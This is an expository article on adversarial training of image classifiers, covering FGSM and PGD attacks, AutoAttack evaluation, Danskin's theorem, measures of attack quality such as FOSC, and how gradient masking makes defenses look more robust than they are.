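# Attack strength in adversarial training, gradient masking and robustness at test time

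## Adversarial training and the attacks it uses

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model withstand inputs altered to fool it. At each training step, an attack algorithm looks for a small change to the input that makes the model err, and the model then trains on the altered input with its correct label. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and most controlled experiments still use them. Developers of language models have since adopted it too. Many other defenses seemed effective when they were published but failed against better attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, counted adversarial training among the few that had remained effective.

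How well adversarial training works depends heavily on the attack used during training. If that attack misses the damaging changes, the model trains on easy inputs, and a better attack can still break it later.

### Losses, budgets and attackers

A classifier gives each class a probability, and its loss on an input measures how badly it did. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights, written θ, to lower the average loss L(θ, x, y) over inputs x with labels y. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts x to raise the loss. Training and attacks both use the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

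An adversarial example is an input altered, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. The limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. Most work on images measures it in the maximum norm, so no number in the input may change by more than ε, though all of them may change at once. The allowed inputs fill a box of width 2ε around the original. CIFAR-10, the standard test bed, contains color pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, set ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 for the larger pictures of ImageNet. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets every color value change by up to eight levels.

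A threat model specifies what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker has only partial information, often just the model's outputs. An attacker without access to the weights can use a transfer attack, which means computing an adversarial example on a different model and using it against the target. This often works because different networks tend to fail on the same altered inputs. The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, lists white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability under separate headings.

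A network's accuracy under attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. A seven-step white-box attack cut its accuracy to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when they computed the same attack on an independently trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when they computed it on a copy trained only on clean images. Tests of robustness therefore usually assume white-box access.

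### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimization problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖∞ is its largest entry in absolute value, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximization, in brackets, finds the allowed change that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower that worst loss.

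This formulation is useful because it does not depend on a particular attack. If the worst loss within the budget is small, no allowed change can do much harm, whatever algorithm the attacker runs. But nobody can compute the worst loss for a network of useful size. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) points out that the inner maximization is NP-hard, so every real training run uses the result of some attack instead. An attack can only find a loss at or below the true maximum, so a low adversarial loss during training may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is poor.

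In each training step, the program runs the attack on a batch of inputs with the weights held fixed, which produces a change for each input. It then treats those changes as constants, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered inputs, and updates the weights. Danskin's theorem implies that this update lowers the worst-case loss when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

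### One step: FGSM

The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It computes one gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and moves every number by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

A model with two inputs shows why this is sensible. Suppose its score is 2x₁ − x₂ and it answers "yes" when the score is positive. The input (0.5, 0.8) has a score of 0.2, and "yes" is correct. To lower the score with ε = 0.1, FGSM moves x₁ down by 0.1 and x₂ up by 0.1. The new input, (0.4, 0.9), has a score of −0.1, so the answer flips. No allowed change can lower the score by more than this drop of 0.3, because changing x₁ lowers it by at most 2 × 0.1 and changing x₂ by at most 1 × 0.1.

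By the same reasoning, the most any linear score can change is ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs while ε stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that invisible changes can therefore have large effects, because thousands of tiny changes all move the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. When they used FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

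On a linear model, then, one step solves the inner maximization exactly. But a deep network's loss is curved, so the gradient's signs can change between x and the corner of the box they point to. That corner is guaranteed to have the highest loss only if the signs stay the same along the way. If a sign flips partway, the rest of the move in that coordinate undoes some of the increase in loss. This curvature makes attacks hard to compute, though it matters less when the box is small. Mądry and colleagues found that at small budgets, FGSM often came close to the result of a longer search. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that at larger budgets, FGSM makes a model look less vulnerable than it is.

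### Several steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent, PGD, deals with curvature by taking smaller steps and computing a new gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the box to the nearest point inside it. In the maximum norm, the projection clips each coordinate separately. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, a coordinate that keeps moving in the same direction is displaced by 0.04, then 0.08, then 0.12, which the projection cuts back to 0.1. On the linear model above, PGD ends in the same corner as FGSM, so the extra steps don't make the attack stronger.

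PGD-10, which takes ten steps, is a common choice for training. Gowal and colleagues used a step size of 2/255 for a budget of 8/255 and found no significant gain from more steps. *SORA* (2026) trains with the same ten-step setting and also with PGD-2, which takes less compute and uses two steps of 4/255. Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, more than the full width of the box, so the search can cross from one face to the opposite one and still change direction. Two steps of 4/255 are just enough to reach a corner from the center.

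PGD usually starts at a random point in the box rather than at x. To map the loss around individual images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same. From this they conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order attack, meaning that no other gradient-based method would find much higher losses. In training they used only one random start per image, since each image would get a new one on the next pass through the data.

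The conjecture has held up only in part. Even on their own MNIST network, increasing the number of random starts in a 40-step attack from one to twenty lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. Croce and Hein compared PGD with a version that sets its step size automatically, which did better than the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. The average gain was under one percentage point. Replacing cross-entropy with a different loss inside the attack lowered accuracy by more than five further points, so the number of steps was not the main problem on many of these models.

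A random start also changes one-step attacks, but for a different reason. FGSM always moves the input to a corner of the box, as far from the original as possible. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that starting from a random point makes the total perturbation smaller on average, so a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, had already found that adding a small random step before the gradient step outperformed plain FGSM at the same budget.

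### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, the term means the share of inputs still classified correctly under a specific attack, which is an upper bound on the ideal figure. The same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, so a robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named.

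AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, fixes the attack so that results are comparable and nobody has to tune anything. It runs four methods in turn, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. Logits are the raw class scores before they become probabilities. This loss divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the highest score and lower-ranked ones.
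- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square, a black-box attack that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries to the model.

The second loss uses a ratio of score differences so that multiplying all of a network's scores by the same number doesn't affect it. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 changes none of the network's answers, but it can push the top probability so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no gradient to follow. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which gradients mislead or stall attacks while successful attacks still exist. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, they found lower robust accuracy than published in all but two cases, and more than ten points lower for 13 models.

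Ordinary classifiers have essentially no robustness by this measure. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that a face-recognition network's test accuracy fell from 95.8% to zero under AutoAttack at ε = 0.031, about 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench as having 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on clean images. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% on clean images, so robust models are still less accurate there.

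A perfect score is probably the wrong target at this budget, which is meant to allow only changes that don't alter what a picture shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the AutoAttack images that fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. The study was small, but its estimate puts the practical ceiling near 90%.

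### What the steps cost

Every PGD step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Ordinary training needs one such pair per batch. Training with T attack steps needs T + 1 pairs, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), so FGSM doubles the number of passes and PGD-10 multiplies it by eleven.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted arithmetic operations and got a somewhat smaller figure. A normal backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so an ordinary training step is equivalent to three forward passes. The attack needs gradients only for the image, not the weights, so its backward pass is equivalent to about one forward pass, and ten attack steps come to 20. Their training loss, TRADES, compares the model's outputs on clean and attacked images and adds another seven. The total is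 27, or nine times the computation of an ordinary step. With plain cross-entropy, the total is 23, a little under eight times.

A seven-step CIFAR-10 run took about four days on one graphics card in 2017, according to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019). Newer hardware has shortened that run, but adversarial training still multiplies the training time for a model of any size.

Whether extra attack steps are worth the added computation depends on the task. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a fast method on CIFAR-10. Only multi-step training scored higher in its comparison, and it took several times as much computation. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), which trains networks to predict the results of actions, found no consistent benefit from using two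 or three steps instead of one.

This raises three questions. Since the extra steps are needed because the loss is curved, can training keep it close enough to linear that one or two steps find nearly the worst change, so that a strong attack takes little computation? Does training against a stronger attack make a model more robust to attacks at test time? And when attacks begin to fail during training, is it because the model has become robust or because the attack no longer finds harmful changes that still exist?

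## What makes a training attack strong

Researchers use "strong attack" in three senses: the attack has a larger perturbation budget, it comes closer to the highest loss possible within a fixed budget, or it searches harder, with more steps, random starts or queries to the model. Each can change without the others.

A larger budget ε changes the problem the attack has to solve. Every change within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so the maximum possible loss can only rise or stay the same. The loss that FGSM finds can still fall, because a larger ε moves the input farther from the point where FGSM computed its gradient.

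One sense of strength is how close an attack comes to the highest loss within the budget. An attack's shortfall is that maximum minus the loss the attack found. This sense matters most for the min-max problem, whose inner part is the maximum loss regardless of the search method. It is also the hardest to check, since the true maximum is unknown.

More search often strengthens an attack only slightly. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained, raising the attack from 40 steps to 100 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%. Running those 100 steps from twenty random starts lowered it to 89.3%, a total drop of 3.9 points for fifty times the computation. More steps can even make an attack worse. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) criticizes an earlier training schedule for using the number of steps to measure difficulty, because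 extra steps may overshoot a good point.

Strength also depends on the model under attack. Mądry and colleagues tried FGSM with and without a small random first step on two CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture. The random step strengthened the attack on the network trained on clean images, cutting accuracy from 32.7% to 25.1%, but weakened it on the network trained with PGD, where accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.3%. Adversarial training changes the weights at every update, so an attack that works well early in training may work badly later.

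### Two explanations for a low loss

Rearranging the definition of the shortfall gives an identity that holds for any model and any attack:

loss found = true maximum − shortfall

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) defined a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the average gap between its worst-case loss and the loss the attack finds. Average loss on a test set is an unbiased estimate of a model's ordinary loss, but average loss under attack is a downward-biased estimate of its worst-case loss. Trying a better attack gives only a lower bound on the obscurity. A defense called PixelDefend scored 75% when they repeated its original evaluation but less than 10% under their own attack, so at least 65 points of its apparent robustness had come from the weakness of the first attack.

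When the attack's loss falls during training, then, the true maximum may have fallen or the shortfall may have grown. Two small models show how alike these can look. Each takes a single number as input, and the attacker may change it by any δ between −1 and 1, so ε = 1. Their losses are:

Model A: 0.1 + 0.1δ

Model B: 0.3 + 0.2δ + 1.3δ² − 1.6δ³

At δ = 0 the slope is 0.1 on A and 0.2 on B. Both are positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 1 on both models and finds a loss of 0.2. For A, that is the true maximum. For B, the loss at δ = −1 is 0.3 − 0.2 + 1.3 + 1.6 = 3.0, so the shortfall is 2.8. With cross-entropy, a loss of 0.2 means the model gives the correct class a probability of 82%, while 3.0 means 5%. FGSM did worse on B than no attack, since the clean loss was 0.3.

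Smaller steps help only a little. The slope of B's loss is 0.2 + 2.6δ − 4.8δ², which is zero at a minimum near δ = −0.07 and at a peak near δ = 0.61. Small gradient steps from 0 climb to that peak and stay there, at a loss of 0.54, whether the attack takes a hundred steps or a million. But if the attack starts below about −0.07, the loss rises to the left, and the same steps reach a loss of 3.0. A random start falls in that region 47% of the time, so five random starts would all miss it only about 4% of the time.

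In the same model, an attack can be stronger in one of the three senses and weaker in another. With a budget of 0.05, FGSM finds B's true maximum of 0.31. With twenty times that budget, the true maximum is almost ten times as high, but FGSM finds a lower value than it did at 0.05. A single step from δ = −0.5 can reach the worst point, but small steps from 0 never reach it, however many the attack takes.

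Suppose we now train B on the point that FGSM returned. The update lowers the loss at δ = 1, where it was already low, but does not target the loss at δ = −1. A and B are equally good by FGSM loss alone, and Tramèr and colleagues argued that one-step training has minima like A and minima like B.

### The argument for strong training attacks

The usual case for a thorough search during training has four premises:

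1. A robust model has a low worst-case loss within the budget, so training should lower that loss.
2. The gradient with respect to the weights, computed at the worst change, shows how to lower it.
3. A strong attack finds the worst change or one close to it.
4. A change close to the worst one gives an update close to the right one.

If all four claims hold, a smaller shortfall in training should produce a more robust model, at least on the training data. The claim that low worst-case loss means robustness follows from how the threat model defines an attack. The other claims need support, most of which comes from Danskin's theorem, a 1960s result about functions that are themselves maxima.

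Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one input, that is, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ. The theorem gives the slope of φ when the weights move in a direction h:

φ′(θ; h) = max over all worst-case δ* of h · ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y)

The dot is the inner product, and δ* ranges over every allowed change that attains the highest loss. If only one change does, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that change. Mądry and colleagues' intuition is that gradients are local and that φ behaves just like the loss at δ* near the current weights. This justifies treating the attack's result as a constant in each weight update.

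The theorem also explains what goes wrong with a weak attack. If the attack finds a change that doesn't maximize the loss, the gradient of the loss at that change may have nothing to do with φ. Model B's update at δ = 1 is an example.

Mądry and colleagues went further, stating as a corollary that the gradient at any worst-case change, provided it isn't zero, gives a direction in which φ falls, even when several changes tie for worst. In their proof, they found that the slope of φ along the gradient is positive and concluded that φ must fall in the opposite direction. That would follow for a smooth function, but a maximum of several functions can have a kink, where it may rise in both directions.

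### When several changes tie for worst

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed that the corollary is false in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Cevher, one of the co-authors, gives a short counterexample in a 2023 lecture, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. Suppose the model has one weight w and the loss is wδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is then |w|. At w = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a worst case. The gradient with respect to w at δ = 1 is 1, so if the corollary were true, lowering w slightly would lower |w|. In fact, lowering w from 0 by any amount raises |w|.

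The problem also occurs when the weights can still be improved, unlike in the previous example, where w = 0 was already the best possible weight. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and only two changes to the input matter, with losses v + 2u and v − u. Lowering v alone reduces both losses. At u = 0 the losses are equal, so the attack can return either change. If it returns the first, a gradient step of size t lowers u by 2t and v by t. The first loss falls by 5t, but the second rises by t, and so does the worst-case loss. If the attack returns the second change, the worst-case loss also rises by t.

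Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near-ties seem to be normal. The end points that Mądry and colleagues found around a single image had nearly equal losses and lay at angles close to 90° from one another. The loss dipped along the line between them, so they were separate peaks. In the two-weight example, if the first loss is higher by 0.01, an update lowers the worst case only while t is below 0.01. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the practical worry that a step that makes a model less sensitive to one adversarial example may leave it more sensitive to others for the same input.

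To remedy this, Latorre and colleagues proposed computing several adversarial examples for each input and combining their weight gradients. In the two-weight example, adding one third of the first gradient to two thirds of the second leaves u unchanged and lowers v, so both losses fall. On CIFAR-10, they found that this method raised robustness faster early in training on networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization (a layer that rescales signals using the statistics of each batch). Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with batch normalization and ReLU, an activation function with a kink at zero. They wrote that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher concedes in the lecture that the lack of descent "does not seem to matter" in practice.

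The example suggests a possible reason. After the first update raises the second loss, the next attack returns the second change, and training then lowers that loss too. After both updates, the first loss has fallen by 4t and the second by t, so two updates can help together even when the first alone makes things worse. This only works if the attack finds the new worst case each time, so there is still a good reason to search thoroughly, even though the counterexample invalidates the proof.

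### Searches that stop short

Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes, and PGD on a deep network can only be expected to find a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues addressed this case by applying the theorem to a smaller region in which the point PGD found has the highest loss. The update then lowers the worst-case loss for an attacker confined to that region. This argument is correct, but the region may exclude points with higher loss. On model B, the peak at δ = 0.61 is the highest point only between about −0.4 and 1, so the result does not cover δ = −1, where the loss is 3.0.

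A small shortfall doesn't guarantee a good update either. In the two-weight example with a gap of 0.01, an attack that returns the slightly milder change has a shortfall of 0.01, but its gradient points more than 90° away from the gradient at the true maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that the version of Danskin's theorem for non-smooth losses, such as those of ReLU networks, requires at least one optimal change, and that a suboptimal one can produce an update of zero, which halts training.

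In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora proved that, for two-layer networks, the PGD attack used in training converges if it maximizes a suitably altered loss. They also bounded the number of training iterations needed when a linear classifier can separate the data. For deep networks on natural images, however, the support for the four premises is mostly experimental.

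The usual attack searches for the change that maximizes cross-entropy, but even a perfect search can select a change that causes no mistake when another would. Cevher's lecture gives an example with a picture of a dog and four classes. One change gives the dog class a probability of 0.49 and the cat class 0.51, so the model errs, with a cross-entropy of 0.71. Another gives the dog class 0.26 and the other three classes 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. The model still answers "dog", but the cross-entropy is 1.35, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy would select this second change over the first.

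*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving the attack and the model different objectives. The model still minimizes cross-entropy, but the attack maximizes the margin by which a wrong class outscores the correct one. A positive margin means the model has misclassified the input. The attack needs a separate search for each wrong class, or nine on CIFAR-10.

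### Measuring the quality of a search

The shortfall can't be measured directly, so researchers estimate it. The simplest way is to run a weak attack and a strong one on the same model and divide the weak attack's loss by the strong attack's loss. A ratio near 1 means that the strong attack found little additional loss. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* puts the multi-step loss in the numerator instead, so there a value well above 1 is the warning sign.

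The ratio overstates the weaker attack's strength when the stronger attack also misses the maximum loss. On model B with ε = 1, FGSM finds a loss of 0.2 and small steps from 0 find 0.54, which gives a ratio of 0.37, but FGSM's ratio to the true maximum is only 0.07. With ε = 0.6, both attacks end at δ = 0.6 with a loss of 0.54, so the ratio is 1 even though the loss at δ = −0.6 is 0.99.

The gradient cosine compares directions instead of losses. For two gradients g and h it is g · h divided by the product of their lengths. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* averages it over inputs x and random points x + η in the box:

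average of cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

The average cosine is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the box, in which case FGSM is exact, and near 0 if the gradients are almost unrelated. Other versions compare the perturbations that two attacks produce. When the input is a single number, each cosine is 1 if the slopes have the same sign and −1 if they don't. The average is 1 for Model A. For Model B, it is −0.32 at ε = 1 and 0.11 at ε = 0.6, so the cosine detects the problem that the loss ratio missed.

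But FGSM can still work when the cosine is below 1. If the gradient turns from (3, 1) to (1, 3) across the box, the cosine drops to 0.6, but both components stay positive, so FGSM still picks the right corner. The cosine also ignores the size of the gradients, so it can be low where the loss is almost flat and no change to the input does much harm.

Wang and colleagues introduced a measure that needs only one attack, the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For an attacked input x′ it is:

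FOSC(x′) = max over z in the box of (z − x′) · ∇ₓL(θ, x′, y)

= ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x′, y)‖₁ − (x′ − x) · ∇ₓL(θ, x′, y)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. FOSC is the largest further gain that the gradient at x′ predicts for a move to any other point in the box. It is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every coordinate with a nonzero gradient has already moved as far as it can in the direction that raises the loss. The two example models give these values at ε = 1:

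| Model and end point | Search | Loss found | Shortfall | FOSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, δ = 1 | FGSM from 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, δ = 1 | FGSM from 0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| B, δ ≈ 0.61 | Small steps from 0 | 0.54 | 2.46 | 0 |
| B, δ = −1 | Small steps from below −0.07 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

FOSC detects FGSM's failure on B without a second attack, but it gives both the stalled search and the successful one a perfect score of zero. It would also be zero at the valley near −0.07, where the loss is lower than on the clean input.

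FOSC is most informative when the loss is concave over the box, meaning it curves downward everywhere. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the shortfall can't exceed FOSC. Wang and colleagues used a stronger form of this condition to prove that approximate searches can be good enough. If the attack brings FOSC down to τ on every input, the average squared gradient of the worst-case loss during training is at most 2K²τ/μ, plus a term that shrinks as training gets longer. Here K bounds how fast the weight gradient changes with the input, and μ is the minimum downward curvature. The stronger condition rules out model B and gives each input a single worst change, which careful gradient steps will find from any start. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the hardest cases, although Wang and colleagues note that the inner problem becomes more concave as ε shrinks.

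In their experiments, FOSC tracked the strength of an attack. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, attacked test images with PGD-10 and sorted the results into twenty groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower FOSC had higher loss and lower accuracy, and both relationships were roughly linear. On individual images, FOSC fell toward zero as the attack took more steps, while the losses leveled off at very different values. That makes FOSC easier to compare across images than the loss.

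*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) combines FOSC with the cosine between successive PGD steps. It argues that, for a one-dimensional input, if FOSC is nonzero and the step lengths add up to more than ε, the step cosine must be below 1. If the steps had all pointed the same way, the attack would have ended at the edge of the box, where FOSC is zero. On model B, sign steps of 0.25 starting from 0 eventually alternate in direction, moving back and forth between 0.5 and 0.75.

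FOSC fails when the gradient vanishes. If a network's scores are so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, FOSC is already zero at the clean input, before the attack has taken a step.

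## Gradient masking and how training can produce it

Gradients that round to zero are only one form of gradient masking. To make the term precise, take an input x and a gradient-based attack that returns the change δ′. The model masks its gradients on x if both of these hold:

- It classifies x + δ′ correctly.
- It misclassifies x + δ for some other change δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The share of such inputs in a test set equals the robust accuracy under that attack minus the ideal robust accuracy. Every imperfect search leaves some gap, so researchers use the term "gradient masking" only when the gradients cause the gap, not when the attack stopped too early. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applies the term to a defense that "does not have useful gradients" for computing adversarial examples.

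Masking also depends on the budget: FGSM misses model B's worst point at ε = 1 but finds it at ε = 0.05.

### Robustness, flatness and overfitting

A masked model can score as well as a robust one under a gradient attack, but only the robust one withstands transfer attacks and gradient-free searches within the budget. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which introduced the term "gradient masking", relied on this difference. In its experiments, a target model robust only to small changes misclassified up to 71.25% of transferred examples.

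A flat loss is not the same as gradient masking. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) attributes masking to smoothing, in which some defenses flatten the model's output and leave the gradients that an attacker needs close to zero. If the flat region covers the whole box of allowed perturbations around a correctly classified input, the model is robust there. If it ends inside the box, the loss may be high beyond it, and an attack that starts on the flat part has no gradient to follow. Masking also doesn't require small gradients. FGSM and PGD in the maximum norm use only the signs of the gradients, so dividing every gradient by a thousand changes neither attack unless the numbers round to zero.

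Gradient masking differs from ordinary overfitting to one attack. If a network has only overfitted to FGSM, it will classify FGSM's perturbations correctly, but those perturbations should still fool other networks. If it masks its gradients, the perturbations computed on it are themselves weak, so they fool other networks less often.

### Masking built into a defense

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defense's design, and they distinguish three kinds:

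- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defense contains an operation that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients vary at random, because the defense randomizes the network or its input. The gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink toward zero or grow out of control, often because the defense feeds its output back through a network many times, which makes the whole computation extremely deep.

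Thermometer encoding is an example of shattering. It replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row stays the same if the value rises to 0.69 and changes by one digit at 0.71, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 to zero, from the 50% that the defense's developers had reported.

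Similar workarounds defeated the other kinds of gradient masking. One defense resized and padded each image at random, and its developers' best attack left it with 32.8% accuracy. They considered an attack over many more random choices computationally impossible, but averaging the gradient over random draws reduced accuracy to zero. PixelDefend, which Uesato and colleagues also broke, has vanishing gradients because a generative model cleans each image first. A simple approximation of the cleaning step's gradient was enough to defeat it.

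These were among nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that were presented as robust to white-box attacks but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and succeeded 45% of the time against the seventh, Defense-GAN. The other two defenses used adversarial training. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and a variant that needed less computation kept 15% at about half that ε.

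Built-in masking can also make adversarial training less effective. The thermometer network seemed to reach 80% accuracy with seven-step adversarial training, but the better attack cut this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a comparatively weak attack and could not adapt to a stronger one.

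Masking can also appear unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that two networks trained on voting data gave attacks gradients of exactly zero. The networks often put all their confidence in one of two classes, and floating-point arithmetic then rounded the gradients to zero. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) traces another case to label smoothing, a common training technique that gives the wrong classes a small share of the target probability. The paper argues that a loss function or training algorithm can produce a loss surface that masks gradients even when none of the three mechanisms above is used deliberately.

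### Two minima of one-step training

One-step adversarial training can produce masking because the attack depends on the model in training. With FGSM, training minimizes

E[ L(θ, x′, y) ], where x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The weights θ appear twice. They determine the loss at the attacked input x′, and through the gradient they also determine which input x′ is. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a flexible enough model can therefore minimize this objective in two very different ways:

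Robust minimum: L(θ, x′, y) ≈ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

Degenerate minimum: L(θ, x′, y) ≈ 0 ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The robust and degenerate minima have the same training loss, but the shortfall is near zero at the robust minimum and nearly as large as the true maximum at the degenerate one.

The weight update lowers the loss at only one corner of the box. A flexible network can achieve this by lowering the loss throughout the box or only near that corner. Model B does the second, so FGSM keeps returning to the same corner and finding a low loss. This happens even though the update has no term that rewards weakening the attack. Differentiating through the attack would not add one, since the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero.

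Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend. They show that the degenerate minimum exists, but not that training reaches it. In some one-step training runs, the change happens suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

### Evidence from ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues looked most closely at an Inception v3 network from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). This large image classifier was trained on ImageNet with a variant of FGSM that takes one step toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, instead of a step that raises the loss for the correct class. When the attack could change each color value by up to 16 levels, this training raised accuracy under the same attack from 29.5% to 73.9%. An iterative version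 of the attack still cut accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network without adversarial training.

Kurakin and colleagues nevertheless saw some indirect protection against black-box attackers, because the stronger iterative examples rarely transferred. About 14% of them transferred between two ordinary Inception v3 networks, compared with 57% of FGSM examples. Tramèr and colleagues tested the remaining possibility, an attack using one-step examples computed on other networks. The table gives the error rates they measured, in percent, at ε = 16/256.

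| Network | Clean images | Direct one-step attack | Best transferred one-step attack | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 43.8 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0 | 26.6 | 36.3 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 38.0 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8 | 21.4 | 31.0 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

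On the ordinary networks, a direct attack does more damage than a transferred one, as expected when the attacker has the weights. On the adversarially trained networks, the transferred attack does more damage. The adversarially trained Inception v3 has an error rate of 22.0% on clean images, 26.6% under the direct attack and 36.3% under an attack computed on a different network, so the transferred attack adds about three times as many errors as the direct one.

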